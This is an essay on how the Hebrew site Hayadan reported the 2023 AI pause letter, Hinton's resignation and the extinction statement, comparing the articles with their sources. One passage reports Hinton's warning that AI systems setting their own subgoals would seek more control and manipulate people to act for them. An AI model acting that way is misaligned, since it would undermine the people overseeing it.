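# How the Hebrew science site Hayadan covered the 2023 AI risk warnings

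## Hayadan, its editor and its AI coverage in spring 2023

Hayadan is a Hebrew popular-science news site that the Israeli journalist Avi Blizovsky founded in 1997 and still edits. Its main subjects include space, biology, medicine, the environment, history and computing. In the spring of 2023, when three public warnings about artificial intelligence made news around the world, the site was publishing something on the technology every four or five days.

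The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. It asked AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI. The letter reached the press on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that it had more than 1,100 signatories. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, announced that he had left Google, in order, as Fortune (2023) put it, "to sound the alarm about the tech". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, issued the extinction statement, a single 22-word sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day, among them Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

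Hayadan reported the pause letter on 31 March and the extinction statement on 31 May, both under Blizovsky's name. On 4 June it published a translated article by a professor in Britain who doubted the extinction scenarios.

### The site and its editor

The best readership figures are Blizovsky's own and date from eight years before the warnings. In *Advocating science and space*, a paper for an astronautics congress, Blizovsky and Inbar (2015) translated the site's name as "The Erudite Person" and reported 350,000 to 400,000 page views a month from about 150,000 unique users, or two to three pages each. They credited the traffic to a high Google ranking, Google News and the many Hebrew Wikipedia articles that link to the site. If the pattern still held in 2023, many readers came to a single article from a search and did not follow the site daily, so someone who found the March report on the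 pause letter may never have seen the sceptical article in June.

Hayadan's rank among Israeli science sites is unclear. Its About page describes it as the country's leading content site for science and technology, but a speaker's biography from Tel Aviv University, *Mr. Ettay Nevo*, describes the Davidson Institute's popular-science site as the largest science website in Hebrew. Neither source gives figures. Hayadan is an old and established site that won an award for science communication in 2009 and another for digital journalism, from the Journalists Association and Google, in 2012.

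Hayadan's articles can also appear on Ynet, one of Israel's biggest news websites, because Hayadan is a content partner of its science channel. It is unclear whether Ynet ran any of the items on the AI warnings. Hayadan also has partnerships with research institutions, universities, museums and associations. The About page does not name them, but the bylines suggest who they are. During 2023 Hayadan published articles signed by Tel Aviv University, the University of Haifa, Ben-Gurion University, Bar-Ilan University, the Technion (Israel's institute of technology, in Haifa) and the Ministry of Science.

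Blizovsky has worked as a journalist since 1983. He covered the environment for a Haifa newspaper in the 1980s, took a degree in economics and management at the Technion in 1993, and was technology and science correspondent in the economic section of the daily *Haaretz* from 1994 to 2000. He founded Hayadan while at *Haaretz*, and since 1999 he has also edited Chiportal, a site about the chip industry. After leaving *Haaretz*, he held various posts at the media group People and Computers for twenty years. He was in the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt when the Philae lander came down on a comet. In July 2026 he was still writing mostly about astronomy, spaceflight and climate for Hayadan, and occasionally about AI.

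The person who reported the AI warnings was an experienced generalist who also covered semiconductors, and he had little help. The About page lists three staff members, one each for editing, business development and systems. The other regular contributors are outside writers and translators.

On its current About page, Hayadan describes its content as based on peer-reviewed scientific articles and says this sets it apart from general news sites. An older copy of the page from 2024 lacks this claim. The standard is reasonable for a new exoplanet or a drug trial, but it was no help to Blizovsky in the spring of 2023, when the news consisted of an open letter, a resignation and a one-sentence statement. None of these was a research paper, so a journalist who wanted to test them had to call someone or read more about the subject.

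### What the AI archive contains

Hayadan keeps a dated listing of its articles on artificial intelligence, with the author, a summary and the number of reader comments for each. From 1 March to 4 June 2023 this AI archive, Hayadan's *artificial intelligence*, has 22 items:

| Byline | Items | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avi Blizovsky | 15 | The pause letter and the extinction statement; chips, start-ups, research news, education, an award |
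| The Conversation | 2 | Automation, migrant labour and birth rates; the sceptical article of 4 June |
| Roey Tsezana | 2 | Whether ChatGPT will replace programmers; AI and the labour market |
| Tel Aviv University | 1 | AI for sustainability and education |
| University of Haifa | 1 | A model that detects pain in cats' faces |
| Voice of Science | 1 | A model that turns written descriptions into animated movement |

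The Conversation is a nonprofit publisher of articles by academics, which other outlets may republish for free. Voice of Science is a website of the Israel Science Foundation, the country's main funder of basic research. Tsezana is a futurist whom Hayadan counts among its prominent writers. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, which spells his name Tzezana, describes him as a research fellow at Tel Aviv University who forecasts the effects of new technologies on society.

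Three of the 22 items concern the warnings. Most of the rest is good news. In March the site covered DenovAI, a new company that meant to find antibodies by machine learning; the Technion's annual AI conference; and an award to Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, whom the award committee praised as an ambassador of Israeli excellence. In April it covered a forecast of growth for the chip industry and a system from the company CorrActions that uses motion sensors to tell when a driver is tired or drunk. On 30 May, the day of the extinction statement, Blizovsky wrote about Israel-1, a supercomputer that the chip company Nvidia was building on technology developed in Israel. He reported on the statement the next day.

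The archive shows worry about jobs as often as worry about catastrophe. Three items deal with jobs and automation (Tsezana's two columns and the May article from The Conversation), and three cover the warnings. Eleven items appeared between the report on the pause letter and the report on the extinction statement. Judging by their summaries, none of them returns to the letter or to what became of its demand.

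The reader comments, by contrast, hint at some interest in the warnings. The archive shows 36 comments for the period, and half of them are on the three items about the warnings: nine on the pause letter, seven on the sceptical article and two on the extinction statement. These numbers are tiny, and an article about a quirk of the English language also drew nine comments, so they are only weak evidence of interest.

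The count of 22 is approximate. Hayadan also files articles by tag, and the listing for one tag, also headed *artificial intelligence*, has three items by Blizovsky from the same weeks that are missing from the archive's 22. One is about how China evaluates its researchers, and another has a summary too vague to place. The third, dated 4 June, is about which jobs AI will affect, and it probably belongs in the count. Hayadan places it directly above the sceptical article in the parent category, so it may be on the neighbouring page of the archive. The tag listing lacks eight of the archive's 22. Combining the two lists gives 25 items, 18 of them by Blizovsky, which hardly changes the proportions.

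None of the summaries in either listing mentions Hinton, which suggests that Hayadan did not publish a separate article about his departure from Google. Because the site files its articles loosely, however, an item under another heading could be missing from both listings.

### What a byline shows

Fifteen articles appeared under one name in about three months. Some of them are easy to trace to outside sources, although the number suggests a reporter assigned to cover AI.

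Hayadan's *Implicit bias in the English language affects everyone*, published under Blizovsky's name on 20 April, reports a linguistic study which found that English speakers associate "improving" something with adding to it. Its quotations from the researcher Bodo Winter, its example about bureaucracy and its anecdote about a chatbot and sugar in coffee all come, in the same order, from the University of Birmingham's press release of 3 April, *English language pushes everyone*. The text probably reached Hayadan through SciTechDaily, an American site that republishes such releases. SciTechDaily's *Unnecessarily Complicated* (2023), published on 9 April, opens with a summary about overcomplicated solutions and a preference for extra layers, which is not in the Birmingham release. Hayadan's article opens with a translation of that summary, and its headline resembles SciTechDaily's. The article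 names the universities and the journal but neither the press release nor SciTechDaily. One commenter complained that it repeated the content of its first paragraph four times. Some repetition is to be expected, because SciTechDaily added its summary to a release that already had one.

The 30 April item, on a program called AI-Descartes that rediscovers scientific equations from data, follows the same pattern. Its summary matches SciTechDaily's almost word for word, allowing for translation into Hebrew and back.

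The source of a third Hayadan item, *Chatbots should not use emojis* (20 March), is harder to trace. It attributes its opinions to "some experts" without identifying them. It discusses ambiguity, unsuitable tone and technical trouble, grants that emojis have their uses, and ends by advising chatbot designers to use them wisely. One English copy of the page closes with a link marked as leading to the scientific article, so a source may well exist, but the text doesn't describe it.

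Rewriting press releases is ordinary practice in science news, and a site with one editor could hardly publish several articles a day without it. It does little harm in an article on a study about verbs, because the release is a fair account by the people who did the work. Sourcing matters more for the AI warnings, because a claim about the pause letter could come from the letter itself, a news agency's summary of it, or general background added later. Blizovsky's byline doesn't show which, and the only way to find out is to compare the article with the letter and the statement.

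### The English version

Hayadan's readers in 2023 read it in Hebrew. According to the site, its English and Arabic editions date from 2024, when it described the English version as automated translation with corrections. The English text of the spring 2023 articles is therefore a later, partly corrected machine translation of Blizovsky's words.

Some errors remained after the corrections. "XNUMX" replaces a number in several places, including the year of the site's founding on the 2024 About page. Blizovsky's first employer appears as "the Haifa department store newspaper", which is almost certainly *Kolbo*, a Haifa weekly whose name is also the Hebrew for department store. Hayadan's *OPEN AI*, a page of headlines and captions, gives Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, four different surnames, all of them wrong.

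Errors like these are easy to spot, but fluent sentences that differ from one copy to the next are more likely to mislead. The emoji article exists in two English versions. In one, a user whose phone cannot display an emoji sees symbols that "are not sold"; in the other, Hayadan's *Chatbots should not use emojis*, the symbols are unfamiliar. A sentence Blizovsky quoted from the pause letter, about the conditions for developing powerful systems, was translated from English into Hebrew and then back into English by machine. In the AI archive, the signatories want to be "confident" that the effects will be positive, while on the page of the report itself they want to be "sure".

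That pair of words matters little, but a harsher or milder adjective in a headline could change a reader's impression of the coverage, and in the English version it might come from the machine translation. Dates, figures, the order of topics and the choice of people to quote are much less likely to change in translation, so they can be compared with the original documents. Judging the tone of a single phrase would require the Hebrew page.

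## The report on the letter asking for a six-month pause

### What the signatories wanted

The pause letter is about 600 words long. The signatories wanted the pause to begin at once, last at least six months, be public and verifiable, and include every important developer. If the laboratories failed to arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The laboratories would spend the pause working with independent experts on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they wanted to stop only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of the largest pools of computing power, watermarks to help distinguish real from synthetic material, legal liability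 for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

The letter's main reason for a pause was that laboratories were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, not even their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and falsehoods; automate every job, even the satisfying ones; build nonhuman minds that could one day outsmart and replace them; or risk losing control of civilisation. It said that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

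The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it, which most researchers accept as a rough measure. The institute expected the pause to affect "a very small pool of actors". It conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, but hoped that competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely.

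### What Blizovsky reported

Blizovsky's report appeared on the day the institute published those answers. Its headline in the English version of Hayadan calls strong AI "dangerous for democracy". The summary below the headline correctly describes the letter's central demand as a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, except that it omits "at least" before the six months. It then quotes the letter's sentence about developing powerful systems only when their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. Blizovsky quoted no other sentence from the letter, and he repeated this one three paragraphs later.

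Blizovsky opened the body of the report with more than a thousand AI experts and technology executives, naming only Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. He then wrote that the letter called for a halt to advanced AI until experts had developed, reviewed and implemented common safety protocols. This differs slightly from the letter, which describes the protocols as work to be done during the pause but does not state that they are a condition for ending it. He named two founders of the Future of Life Institute, the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and described the institute as one of the most vocal organisations calling for regulation of AI.

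Blizovsky then wrote that the signatories "list the main risks" of AI, and gave six, each with a sentence of explanation. The letter contains no such list. Some of the six appear in the institute's FAQs, where it acknowledged the harms that AI systems already cause.

| Risk in Hayadan's list | In the letter | In the institute's FAQs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes |
| Surveillance | No | No |
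| Cyber threats, such as deepfakes | Partly: propaganda, and watermarks for synthetic material | Partly: misinformation |
| Unemployment | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | No | Yes |
| Power concentrated in few hands | Barely: the remark about unelected tech leaders | Yes |

The FAQs are a possible but unconvincing source for the list. They do not mention surveillance or explain the harms one by one as Blizovsky did, and they include environmental damage, which he left out. The list reads more like general background on the dangers of AI that was misattributed. The misattribution is the most serious error in the report, because a reader who had not seen the letter would have no reason to doubt it.

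The illustration seems to be based on the same list. Blizovsky used an AI-generated image, and the caption gives its prompt: autonomous weapons, surveillance, cyber threats, unemployment and a threat to democracy. The first four items match the first four risks in the list, in the same order.

A paragraph on democracy follows, and then four paragraphs on Musk. The Musk paragraphs take up about 200 of the report's roughly 680 words in English and cover his warnings about AI, his part in founding OpenAI, his departure from its board in 2018, and Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers. Blizovsky dated OpenAI's founding to 2014 and credited it to Musk alone, but Musk was one of several people who founded it in December 2015. In a transcript from Rev (2023), OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman places its "very first summer" in 2016. The report ends with one sentence on Wozniak,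 who had also often voiced concern about AI.

### Musk and the missing scientists

Most news outlets led with Musk, the obvious name for a headline. Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Tegmark said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March, that Musk had no role in drafting it. Hayadan's readers learned a good deal about Musk, who had only signed the letter, but nothing about Bengio or Russell, who had helped to shape it.

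Other reporters had already named some of these people. Kahn mentioned two signatories who ran AI companies themselves, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023), published on 29 March, named both Bengio and Russell.

The oddest omission for an Israeli site is Yuval Noah Harari, the historian and bestselling author from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He is sixth on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories, directly after Musk and Wozniak. Mentioning him would have given the story a local angle. The report names no Israelis, although Israeli universities regularly contributed to Hayadan.

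Blizovsky's portrait of Musk is also generous. He wrote that Musk had founded OpenAI and Neuralink to make sure that AI would benefit humanity. He did not mention that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021 and was the institute's largest listed donor. The donations don't discredit the letter, but they were more relevant to the story than Neuralink's plans for the human brain. Blizovsky later became more critical. A January 2024 summary in Hayadan's listing of articles about Musk describes Neuralink, and Musk in general, as having "a problematic history" (in translation).

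### Democracy in the headline, control in the letter

The "strong" in the headline's "strong AI" is probably the letter's "powerful" translated into Hebrew and back into English, rather than part of the philosophical term for a machine with a real mind. The English version of Blizovsky's quotation likewise has "Strong AI systems" where the letter has "Powerful AI systems".

The word "democracy" occurs once in the letter, in brackets near the end of the list of government measures. The signatories wanted institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy", that AI would cause. The question about propaganda and the remark about unelected tech leaders also relate to democracy. The headline therefore has some basis, but it presents a side issue as the main one.

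Blizovsky gave his own reasons for the headline and did not explicitly attribute them to the letter. He wrote that AI could help people sway public opinion and elections, that companies and governments could use it to spread false information, and that unequal access to it could leave influence with a few people or companies. Israelis had held mass protests during the first three months of 2023 against a government plan to weaken the courts, so a headline about democracy had an obvious appeal, though the report does not mention them.

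Bengio (2023), a leading signatory, also saw a danger to democracy. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy* that September, he called for urgent action to protect "democracy, human rights, and our very existence". But his argument differed from Blizovsky's. Bengio feared that a few people in control of superhuman AI would hold more power than anyone in history (quoted in the journal's *AI's High-Stakes Risks for Democracy*). For him the danger to democracy grows with the capability of the systems, which is a reason to stop at a threshold such as GPT-4. Blizovsky's argument does not explain the threshold, because election propaganda and fake news do not need a more powerful system than GPT-4.

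The report barely covers the risk of losing control of AI. It omits the letter's points about the race between laboratories, its admission that nobody can reliably control the systems, and its questions about nonhuman minds and the future of civilisation. The last of the six risks is labelled "control" in translation, but the explanation beside it concerns power in the hands of a few people or organisations. The report comes closest to the idea that AI itself might escape human control in its paragraphs on Musk, who had warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and had compared developing it to "summoning the demon". A reader could easily take this idea for Musk's personal fear, when it was the central argument of a letter that Bengio and Russell had helped to write.

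Blizovsky's report also leaves out the call for a government moratorium. Without it, the demand for a pause looks naive, since no company would want to stop while its competitors carried on. Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions, because DW's report was shorter and still quoted the passage on control, the call for a moratorium and a critic.

### The objections in print

Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, was the critic in DW's report. She thought such statements served to raise hype, saw no need "to pull the handbrake", and asked for more transparency instead. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, argued that the focus on hypothetical, long-term risks distracted from the regulation needed now.

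Complaints from researchers whose work the letter cited were more awkward for the institute. The letter's first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, told Reuters that the letter took many questionable ideas as given and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also found the GPT-4 threshold unclear. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the footnote also cites, objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change.

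On 31 March the four researchers who wrote the parrots paper replied jointly. They liked some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but called its powerful digital minds "imaginary", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that the real problem was companies that exploited people, centralised power and increased inequality. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Timnit Gebru, one of the four, founded DAIR, a research institute, after leaving Google.

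Tegmark answered that short-term and long-term risks both deserved attention, and that citing a paper did not imply its authors supported the letter. Dan Hendrycks, another cited researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter. The critics have the stronger argument about the threshold, which the institute had to explain after publication, but they are less persuasive on priorities, because concern about biased software today is not evidence that future systems will be controllable.

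Blizovsky can hardly be blamed for missing objections that appeared on the same day as his report, but Björklund's had been in print for two days. Hayadan's readers learned from the six-risk list that the letter counted bias and the concentration of power among the main risks, but not that critics accused the institute of neglecting both.

None of the nine reader comments discusses whether six months would be enough or whether the laboratories would comply. One reader calls Musk an "agent of chaos" (in translation) but grants that he is right about regulation, and adds that politicians, including Benjamin Netanyahu, already threaten democracy without AI. Another dismisses the technology as a convenient form of Google search. Several discuss consciousness and whether a machine can know what ice feels like. The reader whose comment is closest to the letter points out that a system can be dangerous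 without being conscious, and compares AI to plants that trick insects into pollinating them.

### A broader misreading at Utopia

Despite its faults, Hayadan's summary of the demand was more accurate than one that the Israeli festival Utopia published later. In their introduction to an essay by the author and playwright Boaz Lavie, Utopia's editors described the Future of Life Institute's letter as a call to halt all research worldwide that would advance AI "in any form", which the signatories had expressly ruled out. Utopia had reprinted the letter on its own site, with the GPT-4 threshold in the line below the title. Its editors also had far more time than Blizovsky, since Lavie's essay gives a signature count from December 2023.

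The difference affects the argument. Lavie explained that he had considered signing but decided against it, partly because AI development was already decentralised, with open-source models and small teams writing code in shared offices in India, France and Israel. He thought no pause could reach them all, and strict regulation would favour the big corporations. This is a good objection to a ban on all AI research, but a much weaker one to a pause in training models beyond GPT-4, since only a handful of companies could afford to train such models in 2023. Readers could see this more easily from Hayadan's first paragraph than from Utopia's introduction.

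Lavie's other objection holds up better. He compared the letter to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all parties would gain from joint restraint but each has a reason not to hold back. Signatories could demand that everyone stop while continuing their own work, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, within months of signing. The signatories proposed the government moratorium to address this, but no government imposed one. The leading companies did not heed the request either, as CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* noted in 2025.

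By then the institute was asking for more than a pause. Its statement of 22 October 2025, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. No Hayadan report on the statement has been found, but the site's articles are loosely filed, so it is hard to rule one out.

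## The extinction statement and Hinton's departure from Google

### Why Hinton left

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and had worked at Google for more than a decade when news of his resignation broke on 1 May 2023. He had given notice in April. Metz (2023) interviewed him at home in Toronto for *The New York Times* and reported, in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton said that part of him now regretted his life's work.

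In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a neural network, a mathematical system that learns from data. It learned to recognise flowers, dogs and cars in photographs. Google paid $44 million for the company the three had started, and Sutskever later became OpenAI's chief scientist.

Hinton had long thought such networks inferior to the human brain. He changed his mind in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using far more data. He had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or longer to become smarter than people, but he told the *Times* that he no longer thought so, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

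Hinton explained himself more fully at a conference two days after the *Times* article. Brown reported the talk for MIT's business school in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton said that many copies of one model can run on different machines and share whatever any of them learns, while people have to teach each other slowly. He worried that someone would give such systems the ability to set their own subgoals. He expected they would soon find that more control helps with almost any goal, and if they were much smarter than people, they could manipulate people into acting for them. He had no solution, and though he said halting development might be rational, he thought it naive to expect that while companies and countries competed. His more immediate worries included lost jobs and an internet so full of fakes that people could no longer tell what was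 true.

Metz had written that Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Hinton thought readers could take this to mean that he had left to criticise Google, and he denied it on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". In later tweets, which the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2023) collected, he said he might have over-reacted and was "just correcting a nuance". The nuance affects how much weight readers give his warning, since people tend to discount what a former employee with a grievance says about the old firm. Hinton blamed competition more than Google. He told Metz that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine and forced Google to race.

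Small sites were evidently not the only outlets to misattribute statements. DW carried the correction on 2 May but wrongly quoted Hinton as saying that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". The phrase comes from the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed, and Metz had attributed it correctly.

### Hinton in Hayadan

Hayadan's AI archive has no item on Hinton's resignation from Google, and none has turned up elsewhere on the site. Hayadan's tag page for him, *Jeffrey Hinton*, lists four articles, all from the time of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics or later. The page is poor evidence that Hayadan did not cover the resignation, however, because it also lacks the 31 May 2023 report in which Blizovsky named Hinton. A short item from early May could also be missing.

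Hayadan had an obvious occasion to catch up in October 2024, when Hinton shared the Nobel Prize with John Hopfield of Princeton for work on machine learning with neural networks. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) reported that Hinton repeated his warning about AI and spoke of regret on the day of the announcement. Two of the four tagged items are news reports of the prize, and their summaries mention only the research.

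The third is a translated essay from The Conversation, *AI was central to two of 2024’s Nobel prize categories*, by Cristianini (2024), a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath. In Hayadan's version, *Artificial intelligence plays a major role in two categories* (2024), he links backpropagation, the training method Hinton helped develop, to ChatGPT and to DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He also asks whether the work counts as physics, and who should get the credit when AI tools contribute to a discovery. He mentions neither the resignation nor the warnings.

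The fourth is *A brief history of artificial intelligence* by Uri Fogel of the Davidson Institute. Fogel explains Hinton's layered networks with the example of a program that separates pictures of hot dogs from everything else. He closes with a disagreement among experts about whether progress will continue or slow down, not about AI's dangers.

Neither article was about risk, so the omission is understandable. Still, a reader who knew Hinton only from these two articles would see him as a pioneer who had finally been recognized, and would not know that he had spent the previous seventeen months warning people about the result of his work.

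### What Blizovsky got right on 31 May

David Krueger, an AI researcher at Cambridge, first proposed the extinction statement, according to a CNN report on WRAL TechWire. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, published in *The New York Times*, Roose (2023) reported that the Center for AI Safety initially showed the statement to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and that it then reached the big laboratories, where employees signed it. Roose also noted that Hinton had left Google earlier that month.

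Blizovsky focused his report on Sam Altman. Altman is the subject of the first sentence, and the last paragraph is about how much weight his support adds. The focus is easy to defend, since the head of the company behind ChatGPT had just signed a warning about extinction.

The middle of the report is sound. Blizovsky translated the full statement and noted that it has only 22 words in English. According to the English version of Hayadan, the statement's "harvester" is meant to bring the widest possible agreement. Blizovsky almost certainly wrote "brevity", which has the same spelling as "harvester" in Hebrew. He was right about its purpose, since Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he had wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks or the remedies.

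Blizovsky then translated the preamble, in which the centre explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, but he didn't explain why. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. Hinton was an even better example of this difficulty, because he had kept quiet about the companies until he left Google. Blizovsky named him in the next paragraph, but only as a winner of the 2018 Turing Award.

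That paragraph lists Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and two of the three researchers who shared the award, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It adds that the third, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not sign. Roose had reported the same facts a day earlier. Quartz, a business news site, wrongly listed LeCun among the signatories. Blizovsky gave no reason for LeCun's absence, which was the only hint in his report that experts disagreed. The Center for AI Safety's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions in a list of notable names that Meta's leaders had not signed.

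Every signatory Blizovsky named works in AI. The press release also highlighted philosophers, legal scholars, nuclear scientists, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia. One signatory from outside AI, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, would have suited Hayadan, which often covers the environment.

### A programme the signatories never wrote

The first serious problem in Blizovsky's article is the inclusion of Elon Musk. The summary says Altman joined "a number of prominent figures, including Elon Musk and Stuart Russell", in calling for caution, and the second paragraph repeats the sentence. Russell signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Musk is not among the fifty leading names displayed with it, although two co-founders of his company xAI are. A *Fortune* column, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), also noted his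 absence: "No Musk or Woz, though".

Most readers would have counted Musk as a signatory, because the next sentence is about what "the letter" emphasises, though Blizovsky may have meant only that Altman now shared a concern Musk had expressed in March. Pairing the two men also hides a disagreement over the pause letter, which Altman had not signed and had criticised for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The statement he signed in May did not ask for a pause.

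Blizovsky then made a larger error in describing how the new letter differed from earlier warnings. He wrote that it was more urgent, focused on policy and regulation, and emphasized collaboration. He also said it called for proactive steps, an international framework for responsible development, and the sharing of knowledge and resources between countries, researchers and companies. His three paragraphs on this run to about 130 words in English, six times the length of the statement they are supposed to describe.

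Almost none of the programme Blizovsky described is in the statement. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a "global priority" and named two other risks of the same rank. One could stretch "global" into a wish for cooperation and "priority" into a sense of urgency, and the preamble does call the risks of AI "important and urgent". But the signatories gave no timescale, so Blizovsky had no basis for writing that they rejected the idea of a distant danger. They also proposed no regulation. Hendrycks told Roose he had left it out because a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". Blizovsky's remark about brevity and broad agreement should have made him suspicious of the programme he described a few paragraphs later.

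The comparison with earlier warnings is also backwards. The pause letter was the one that proposed policies: a moratorium, new regulators, audits and liability for harm. In March, Blizovsky reported the request for a six-month pause but not the call for governments to impose one if the laboratories failed to act, which may be partly why regulation looked new to him in May.

Some of the ideas were circulating that week. In the press release, Hendrycks said that reducing the risk would "require global action", and he compared the effort needed to the cooperation that had reduced the danger of nuclear war. Altman and two colleagues had recently proposed an international organisation for AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Altman also supported government licences for the makers of the largest models. Blizovsky's paragraphs mention no agency or licences and are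 general enough to fit almost any appeal about AI, though a journalist in a hurry could have confused these ideas with the statement. He had made much the same mistake in March, when he attributed to the signatories a list of risks that they had not written.

Blizovsky's opening resembles the headline of Meyer's column, which says that Altman has signed a new open letter and continues with "what's different about this 'extinction' statement". Blizovsky also began with Altman and a new open letter, then wrote that the letter stood apart. The likeness isn't enough to show that he used the column. If he saw the headline, he made little use of the column itself, because Meyer's answer was nearly the opposite of his. Meyer's differences were that the statement was a single sentence, that leading figures who had stayed out in March signed it, that Musk and Wozniak did not, and that it proposed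 no pause or policy.

Meyer thought the statement's lack of detail had helped to attract people like Altman. He argued that the statement played up the power of their technology and committed them to nothing that "could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". Blizovsky's readers could not have arrived at this criticism, because they had just read that Altman supported regulation and an international framework. Altman did favour both, but signing the statement did not commit him to either.

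### The critics and the answer to them

Blizovsky quoted only the statement and its preamble. He included no comment from Altman, Hendrycks, a critic or an Israeli researcher. The story had an Israeli connection through Sutskever, who signed the statement and had spent much of his childhood in Jerusalem.

The warnings drew criticism. Emily Bender, a computational linguist and one of the four researchers who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, said on Twitter that people should worry about the real harms done by corporations, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Baker said such talk distracted from biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and AI's energy use. The media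 theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to a man in a fight who shouts "hold me back!", though he granted that most of them meant well. Meyer himself worried more about slow damage like that done by social media, and he feared a moral panic that would lead to bad policy.

Baker's charge of self-interest is somewhat plausible for Altman, whose company was racing to build the technology he warned about. It is much less plausible for Hinton, who had resigned from Google before he signed, or for professors with no AI product to sell. Hinton's resignation is therefore one of the better pieces of evidence that at least some of the fear was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right. Hayadan's readers did not have this evidence.

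Hendrycks answered the complaint about distraction on the day the statement came out. "Societies can manage multiple risks at once," he wrote, adding that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. He was right that societies can do both. Nothing in the statement prevents a government from regulating biased software, and the press release calls it crucial to address the harms people already feel. But the critics' point was that attention is limited, and neither they nor Hendrycks gave evidence about whether talk of extinction would leave enough of it for other problems.

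Meyer asked McKibben whether he was drawing attention away from climate change. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that people might deal with one of these problems in time. His answer deserves more weight than either side's assertions, because few people had more to lose if public concern shifted to another problem.

A one-man newsroom writing a day after the event could not have covered all of this, but it could easily have replaced the paragraph on sharing knowledge and resources with a sentence from Bender or Hendrycks.

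### Two suspicious readers

The report drew two comments, both from readers who distrusted the signatories. The first commenter called Altman smart and suspected him of trying to stop countries from banning GPT. Such bans were a real possibility, as Italy had blocked ChatGPT for most of April. The commenter reached a conclusion close to Meyer's independently of the article.

The second commenter points out that films had been warning about AI since the 1980s, and mocks the developers for building it first and raising the alarm afterwards. The commenter calls them "tortured saints" (in translation) who want to be like Einstein, who merely signed a letter and stayed free of guilt. That letter, from 1939, urged the American government to look into atomic weapons. Hendrycks also compared the signatories to atomic scientists who had warned about their own creation, but he meant it as praise.

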